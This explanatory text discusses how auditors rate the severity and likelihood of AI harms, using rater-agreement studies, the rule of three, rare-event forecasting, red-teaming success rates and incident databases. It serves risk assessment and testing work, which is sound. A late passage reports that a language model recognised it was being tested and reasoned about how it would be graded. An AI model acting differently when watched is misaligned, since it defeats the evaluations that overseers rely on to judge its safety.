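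This test requires asking why the company keeps the pictures, which the booth's chart doesn't cover. Customers get something in return for the risk if the company stores the pictures for an hour so that they can order another print, but they bear a risk for the company's benefit if it keeps the pictures for five years to train its next smile detector. The likelihood and severity of a leak on any given day could be the same in both cases.

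An audit team may have only two engineers and six weeks. If it doesn't rank the failures, it will still deal with them in some order, probably starting with the easiest. Under Principle 24 of the UN principles, companies that can't address everything at once should begin with the most severe impacts and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. That rule puts the leak before the missed smiles, and nobody needs to guess the leak's probability. But the rule helps less when many rows are severe, as with the two kinds of error that the child abuse tool can make.

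The objection is strongest when a company uses a score to decide that a violation is acceptable, and weakest when it uses the score to decide what to work on next. A team can rank its rows to plan its work and still set limits that no score can override, as O'Neil's firm does when it colours a cell red for a violation of the law.

### Two hospital teams and the same drugs

All of these schemes assume that competent teams would give roughly the same answers. The best-known test of that assumption comes from hospitals. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) examined the work of two teams they had recruited in 2009 from two large teaching hospitals in one English National Health Service trust. Each team carried out an FMEA of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, from prescription to monitoring.

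The two teams described the process in much the same way, with five main steps. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, about a third of each. Shebl and colleagues' 2009 paper gives the overlap as 17% because it counts all 100 entries. The teams' severity scores and final priorities also differed markedly, so the two hospitals would have spent their money on different problems. AHRQ, a US government health agency, said in its summary of the study that the teams did not reach similar conclusions about the failures or their severity.

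The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks. The same method gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures. The teams found 83 between them, so about 64 would be on neither list. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to think of. Some failures are much more obvious than others, which would make the true number higher.

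In the 2012 study, Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. They found 52 reports involving the two drugs, of which 22 met their criteria. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22. Neither team had listed the types in the other nine. Seven of these were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

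People may find it easier to imagine a wrong action than a failure to act. A booth team could make the same mistake by listing hackers and careless contractors but forgetting that the nightly deletion might not run, which is the kind of gap STPA is meant to find.

The teams' severity and probability scores matched the incident records no better than the lists did, and neither set of scores correlated significantly with the records. Staff who reported the incidents had rated them all as "no harm" or "minor harm", but the teams gave the matching failures severity scores mostly between 5 and 7 out of 10, and some as high as 8, which meant major injury. The teams also expected most of these failures at least once a month, while the staff mostly expected a repeat about once a year.

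Shebl and colleagues suggest that the severity ratings differed because the staff who reported an incident had seen what happened to the patient, whereas the teams had to imagine it and perhaps presumed the worst. If so, both ratings could be right, because the teams were describing the bottom row of a table like the one for the leak and the staff were describing the top row.

The incident records are a poor standard for judging the teams' estimates. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' notes, and another in which staff reported 1% of prescribing errors. The teams' high estimates of frequency may therefore have been closer to the truth than the database. With only 13 matching incidents, nearly all of them mild, the study could also have missed a real relationship between the scores. And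 two teams in one trust can't show how much teams differ in general, especially as only 14 of the 70 people invited took part. The study does show that two groups of professionals can follow the same instructions and agree on how a process works, yet list different dangers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with two teams filling in an ethical risk analysis chart for an AI system.

### Do raters agree about harms from AI?

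The closest evidence comes from people who rate the outputs of AI systems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about conditions such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They used a written rubric with five-point scales, including one for the severity of potential harm and one for its likelihood. Beforehand they spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences, more preparation than many audit teams get.

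The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on severity and likelihood. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ mainly because the replies differ, and close to 0 when they differ only because of the raters and error. The correlation was 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the figure for severity to 0.406. Across all the scales, the psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicide than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

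The correlation was low even though the psychiatrists' severity scores typically differed from one another's average by about half a point or less. This can happen if most replies deserve nearly the same score, because even small differences between raters will then outweigh the differences between replies. In that case, the ratings would be tolerable for judging whether the replies were mostly harmless or mostly harmful, but useless for ranking them, which is what a risk chart is for.

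The study also found that severity and likelihood ratings correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk and hardly distinguished severity from likelihood. If auditors do the same, a chart's two columns contain much less information than they seem to, and combining them mostly counts one impression twice. The ratings might also correlate because more severe harms really do tend to be more likely, but a correlation that high would be surprising for harms in general. In the booth example, the more severe of the two harms is the less likely one.

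In interviews, the three psychiatrists explained their ratings with different ideas of good care. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't detect. Jafari and colleagues argue that such disagreement is about values, so more training would not remove it and an average of the ratings would not represent anyone's view.

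On some of the scales, the psychiatrists may have disagreed because they had different views about what chatbots ought to do, but part of the disagreement seems to come from a gap in the rubric. One scale rated how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help. A rubric that specified which was required would have brought their scores closer together, even if they still disagreed about what chatbots ought to do. The paper is also unclear about which end of the harm scale is worse. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. Its description of the third psychiatrist as consistently strict depends on high scores meaning more harm.

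Raters seem to agree more on the kind of harm than on its severity. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children and had coders independently classify a random sample of 150. Their agreement was acceptable for the category of harm but only moderate for the failure mode and for flags marking the worst cases. MIT states that its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is a low standard if experts agree as poorly as the psychiatrists did.

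### Different countries, different raters

Raters disagree more when they come from different places. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content, from clickbait to child abuse images. Each person saw a random half of the list. For each item, they named the fine that the person who posted it should pay and the amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two amounts to measure severity.

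No two countries ranked the harms identically, but correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. People agreed most about the worst and the most trivial content, and least about content in the middle, where a team most needs help setting priorities. By one measure, the sale of marijuana divided the countries most. Sexualised content about minors and images of self-injury each had a gap of 45 places between their highest and lowest country rankings. Rankings were more consistent for the group of harms that included privacy violations, which had a median rank between 15 and 22 out of 66 in every country. This slightly supports a company's use of one severity rating for leaks everywhere.

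Jiang and colleagues also asked people to rate how upsetting each item was on a five-point scale, which made the differences look smaller. In the United States, child exploitation images scored 4.68 and clickbait 2.48. Measured in money, the first was about 15 times as severe as the second. That figure is inexact because the researchers subtracted each person's lowest answer before comparing people, which exaggerates ratios. But the scale's upper limit is a real problem, because a person who has already given a 5 to a bad beating has no higher score left for a murder. The booth's "high" band has the same defect, since it would include both a leaked photo and a death.

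The answers came from about 200 Facebook users per country. A fine measures both how much harm someone did and how much they deserve punishment. When a booth fails to detect a smile, there is no culprit to fine in the same sense.

Raters within one country can differ too. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated safety reviews of AI-generated images with different groups of raters, and reports that Generation Z raters caught more cases of bias than millennials or Generation X. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that Generation X raters tracked finer differences in the severity of sexual and biased images. The second result is harder to interpret because raters were scored against experts who followed guidelines. A group that scores badly may be insensitive to severity, or it may disagree with the guidelines.

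The people who fill in a chart usually know more about the technology than the people it could harm, and they may worry about it less. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academics who work on AI with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI's future. In the August 2025 version of the paper, the academics' average rating of the risk to themselves was 19 on a scale from −100 to +100, and the public's was 35. In overall judgments of whether a development was good or bad, perceived benefits counted about three times as much as perceived risks for the academics and about twice as much for the public.

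The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and the academics were a convenience sample, mostly men and mostly in Germany. The scenarios ranged from job creation to the destruction of humanity. Participants also rated the risk to themselves, which depends on likelihood and their own circumstances as well as severity. A professor may see little risk in an automated benefits decision because she will never apply for benefits. The same could happen at the booth company, where the security staff rate the severity of a leak but probably don't have their own faces in the stored data.

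## What can tests show about how often a system will fail?

Raji and colleagues rate likelihood using adversarial tests, in which the share of failures depends on how hard the chosen inputs are. This makes likelihood harder to rate than it looks, though it may seem easier than severity because auditors can run a system many times and count the failures.

Suppose the booth's auditors photograph people in dim light, wearing hats or sunglasses, and the detector misses 40% of their smiles (an invented figure, like all the booth's numbers). Such photos add two percentage points to the overall miss rate if they make up 5% of the photos taken in real use, and eight points if they make up 20%. The auditors therefore have to know how common the hard cases are to turn the failure rate on them into a rate in use. A booth company could find out by watching a few booths for a week, but a company releasing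 a chatbot would have to know what share of its users will try to misuse it, and how skilfully.

Testers of language models call this work red teaming, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do something it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of the rates people compare are not comparable. One team might try an attack once, while another tries it 100 times and counts a success if any attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the same attack on the same model scores 1% with the first team and 63% with the second. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers provoke the harm, how they score the answers, what threat they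 have in mind and how they sample.

Red teaming can still provide good evidence about whether a system is safe. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one. If the campaign fails, that result is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Ordinary test prompts would have to produce about 4,400 answers, none harmful, to provide equally strong evidence that a harm occurs once in 2,000 answers rather than once in 1,000. If the campaign also broke 85% of safe models, its failure would be very weak evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them would require models that testers already know to be safe or unsafe. In any case, a failed attack doesn't provide the frequency that the likelihood column requires.

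### What a clean record rules out

The booth's 1,000 photos of expected customers do give a failure frequency, but it is uncertain. The 15 misses among 100 people over 65 give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 23%. The method used to calculate this range captures the true rate in about 95% of such experiments. The chart's "high" band begins above 10%, so the auditors can't be sure that this row belongs in it. For the 45 misses among the other 900 customers, the interval is about 4% to 7%. The difference between the two groups is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

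After retraining, the detector missed 6 of 100 older customers' smiles, and the row's priority fell to low. But the interval runs from about 3% to 12%, so the true rate could still be "high". If the detector had missed 15 smiles in 250 photos, also 6%, the interval would end just below 10%.

Rare and severe failures usually don't show up in a test at all, and the auditors then have to interpret a count of zero. Let p be the chance of failure on each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

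(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for medical trials. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, but only for more than 30 cases.

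| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that passes all 1,000 tests could thus still fail 3,000 times a day. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a team needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the team needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

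The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which is 0.04% after 1,000 clean tests. In their example, a hospital had put two of about 500 feeding tubes in the wrong place, a rate of 0.4%. It then introduced an extra X-ray check, and the next 125 insertions went well. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the new procedure, which makes it look six times as risky as the old one. Their formula gives 0.32%.

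An audit team could make the same mistake by entering an observed rate in one row of the chart and an upper bound in the next. The row with the fewest tests would then tend to look the most dangerous. Quigley and colleagues also warn that combining several upper bounds gives a result more pessimistic than any of them. A chart should therefore label each number as an observed rate or an upper bound, and preferably give both for a severe harm.

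The rule also works only if the tests are independent. Suppose the 1,000 photos show only 50 people, 20 times each, and the detector treats all the photos of one person alike. The auditors then have only 50 independent tests, and finding no misses shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 6%.

For the leak, the closest thing to a clean test is one booth running for a year without leaking, or one clean booth-year. If 500 booths run for a year without a leak, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6% per booth per year. Supporting the security staff's guess of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean booth-years, which is 60 years for 500 booths. These figures assume that each booth stores its own pictures. If all the booths send them to one server, a year of running 500 booths counts as only one year of observing one system.

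Kaur applies similar reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for testing language models. AdvBench is big enough to show with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below 1%, which takes only 299 harmless answers in a row. But it can barely distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, because a run with no harmful answers is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and concludes that they are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For the rare harms, Kaur recommends seeking other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

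### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The aerospace standard that Raji and colleagues cite allows at most one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

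In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years and still have only one failure from which to estimate a rate.

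Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, leaving those that seldom cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

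Littlewood and Strigini also have a simple formula for what a clean record promises. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting another million.

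Engineers usually know more about a system than this formula assumes. They may know that the design is simple, or that earlier versions worked well for years. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such knowledge counts, but they calculate that to be justified in expecting a million hours of operation after 1,000 hours of testing, an observer would essentially have to have believed in the million hours already. Most of the confidence would then come from that prior belief, which someone would have to defend on other grounds.

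These calculations are less discouraging for systems that testers can run much faster than real life. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives one input a month in service, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, agree that cheap computing has made very large test runs feasible. They think the doubt is then about whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the procedure for marking each result can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on how reliable anyone can show a system to be. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers have the resources to gather.

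A computer could process three million photos fairly quickly. But the booth company would need three million different, realistic photos, each correctly labelled for whether the person was smiling. If people labelled them with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 labels would be wrong, and the company could not pick out a failure that occurs once in a million photos.

### Forecasting from near misses

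The rule of three counts every pass the same, although some came closer to failing than others. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. A tester who asks only once will probably record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measure how close each request comes to producing a failure. They use the closest ones to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more requests than they tested.

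1. They collect test queries and estimate, for each one, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and keeps very small probabilities distinguishable.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score higher than ψ.
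4. They extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries they expect in use. The score at that point is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its own equation for the line.)
5. They convert the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))), which is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight when plotted this way. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which the factor is two thirds:

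| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

A company that tested 1,000 such queries once each would very probably see no failures. But it should expect 100,000 queries to include one that causes a failure about once in every 60 tries. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can also approach certainty even if no single query is very likely to cause one.

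Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Anthropic's models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, an error that would make a developer overconfident. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

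Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little absolute difference, but they would matter to a developer planning for billions of queries. A forecast within a factor of ten counts as a success here, yet it could easily put a failure in the wrong band of a chart, since the booth's "mid" band runs from 1% to 10%.

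In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, or a keyword in it, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of answers. But a model can give the same harmful information in many other words. In a smaller trial, they sampled whole answers and counted any that contained the keyword. When no test query in this trial had succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. The researchers never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so forecasts for billions of queries remain an extrapolation.

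### Making rare outputs common enough to count

The method requires a probability for every test query. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeating the same question requires tens of thousands of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of answers needed by using importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often produces harmful ones, and then correct for the difference between the two versions.

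Suppose they draw k answers, x₁ to xₖ, from the unsafe version. For each answer, p(x) is the probability that the original model would give it, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. A judge, itself a language model, sets h(x) to 1 if the answer is harmful and to 0 if it isn't. The estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose that 250 of 500 answers drawn from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those 250 (invented figures). The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original model is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers drawn from the original model would have a 95% chance of including nothing harmful.

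In experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The estimates can be wrong if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original would give, because the result then depends on a few answers that count very heavily, or misses them entirely. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside auditor who can only chat with the model can't use it.

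Angell and colleagues also showed how much a test can miss if it takes only one answer per request. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also had a rate of 1.6% with one answer, but 63.9% with 10,000, so a one-answer test would have rated the two models equal.

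The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, and some of those requests may have produced only one in 10,000. With so many answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model seem to fail on 63% of requests. Errors on that scale probably don't explain the result, because the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests from another model, Olmo-3-7B. But it could make more mistakes with Llama's style of answer.

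Wording also affected the results greatly. The researchers had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore misestimate how often a model will answer harmfully on a topic by several orders of magnitude.

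They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the requests at random, so nearly all the "unseen" ones were rewordings of requests they had already measured. Predicting the results for new topics would be harder.

### From the test to real use

Both methods still need test inputs that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues draw both groups of queries from the same source, but acknowledge that real attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. Littlewood and Strigini had the same difficulty with ordinary software, because an operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

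Developers' usual tests before a release don't provide such inputs. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, companies mostly choose prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI has tried replaying old conversations instead. It keeps the beginning of a real conversation, lets the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the reply is bad. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that the company registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for the kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

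The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and at worst by roughly a factor of ten, according to a blog summary, The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). With the typical error, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be predicted as about 15 or 7. That is accurate enough to choose a likelihood band for many common failures, although OpenAI was testing its own method. The method can't replay questions that nobody has asked yet, and it is still limited by the rule of three for rare failures: if a behaviour never appears in 100,000 replays, it could still occur three times in every 100,000 conversations.

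The judge also has to identify harmful answers correctly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines the criteria for harmfulness used in red-teaming papers and how differences among them affect the results. It also cites evidence that people judge the same content differently across languages and cultures. When a test finds no failures but the judge notices only half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The team can correct for this only if it knows what share the judge misses, and the three psychiatrists' poor agreement about chatbot replies suggests that even specialists may not provide a reliable standard for checking.

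Finally, the system has to behave the same way in use as it does in tests. Unlike a smile detector, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that in at least half of the runs of one contrived test, the model reasoned about how it would be graded. Running more tests of the same kind won't solve this, because the model may recognise those too.

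Even an exact failure rate would only describe what the system does, while the chart is supposed to rate harm to people. Littlewood and Strigini note that to know how a computer affects the safety of an industrial plant, engineers must also know how likely each kind of computer failure is to cause an accident. At the booth, if the detector misses the smiles of 15% of older customers and two thirds of those customers get their picture on a second try, 5% of older customers are left without one. A chatbot's harmful answer leads to an injury only if someone reads it, believes it and is able to act on it. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues count answers, so an auditor who uses their figures still has to estimate how often an answer leads to an injury.

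## What can past incidents show about likelihood?

The booth company has never had a leak that it knows of, but other companies that hold face images have. In August 2026 a people-search service called ClarityCheck left a database of more than 9 million face images open to anyone, according to a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. From cases like this an auditor might calculate a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure in a comparable group of cases:

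rate = reported incidents / (share reported × exposure)

An auditor can look up the number of reports but usually doesn't know the share of incidents that people report, the exposure, or the incident rate.

Suppose a search finds 12 reported leaks among companies that store face images, and that these companies' systems have run for a total of 40,000 deployment-years (one deployment-year is one system running for one year). These numbers and those in the table are invented.

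| Share of leaks reported | Exposure (deployment-years) | Leaks that happened | Rate per deployment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40,000 | 15 | 0.0375% |
| 10% | 40,000 | 120 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% |

All three rates fit the same 12 reports, but the last is 32 times the first and would move the leak from the booth's "low" band to "mid". Chance is the smallest of the three uncertainties. A 95% confidence interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21, and more reports would narrow it.

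A reporting share of 10% is not especially pessimistic, given that hospital staff in one comparison reported only 1% of prescribing errors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between a harm and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record of it and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. A leak might fail at the first stage if a thief quietly copied the booth's pictures and no one noticed. If 70% of the leaks that reached each stage passed it (an invented figure), about 12% would reach the database.

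### Where the reports come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors sort them into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. By the end of July 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

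At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July concern Kosovo. Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, had seen reports of fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local news. The count therefore doesn't show that a tenth of the world's AI incidents happen in Kosovo, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as frequencies.

The OECD's monitor is much more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then label each AI-related event an incident if harm has happened, a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, or unrelated. In early December 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, about twelve times as many as the AIID.

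Part of the difference comes from what the monitor counts. Its hazards for 2 December include Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a talk the Greek prime minister gave to students about deepfakes. It also gathers articles about an event for only four days, so later coverage may appear as a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general commentary.

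*How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that all 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker, which supplied one of the severity scales described earlier, come from the AIID. An auditor who finds the same leak in both has therefore not found two independent records of it. The paper also reports that nobody has yet completed a systematic check of how the tracker's language model classifies incidents. The AIID and the OECD's monitor rely on much of the same news coverage, so the overlap between them can't show how many incidents both have missed.

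Journalists prefer surprising events, and very few of the incidents they report reach the AI Incident Database (AIID). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that such data reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur. One prolific contributor told the researchers that the search for articles about an incident ended when new ones added nothing interesting, or when time ran out.

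Where an incident happens and how well known the company is also affect whether it gets counted. In AIAAIC, another public collection, 46.9% of incidents came from the United States and 5.9% from China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage contain too many cases involving large, English-speaking companies. A leak at a famous American photo company would probably make the news, but the booth's missed smiles never would. Some harms also happen too gradually to be recorded as an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the example of a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

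These biases also change over time, which makes it hard for an auditor to compare one year with the next. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each new incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that growing under-reporting is the stronger effect, but presents this only as a suspicion.

Exposure to AI also changes, so incident reports can rise even if AI isn't becoming more dangerous. In TIME, Harry Booth (2026) wrote that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. Over part of that period, ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled, from 140 million to 300 million during 2024, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share doesn't measure harm per use, because it would also fall if newspapers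 printed more articles about AI companies' profits.

New reporting laws will help only a little. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell authorities about serious incidents involving certain systems, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. Even a complete public list would not show how much people use each system.

### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

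Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77.

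The share of human drivers' injury crashes that are reported to police still has to be estimated. An estimated 32% go unreported, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so a reader who distrusts the correction can still accept most of the result.

Waymo has an interest in that result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found much the same. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers first had to clean the data heavily. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged only 22% serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported to the police. These included 50 crashes of cars run by Cruise, another robotaxi company. Cruise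 published no mileage, so there is no way to tell whether 50 was high for the distance its cars drove.

The number of crashes can rise while the rate per mile falls. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes of automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Some of that fall may be due to a change in reporting rules. IIHS notes that until the regulator changed its rules in 2025, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. If they stopped reporting such scrapes, the rate would fall without any change in the driving.

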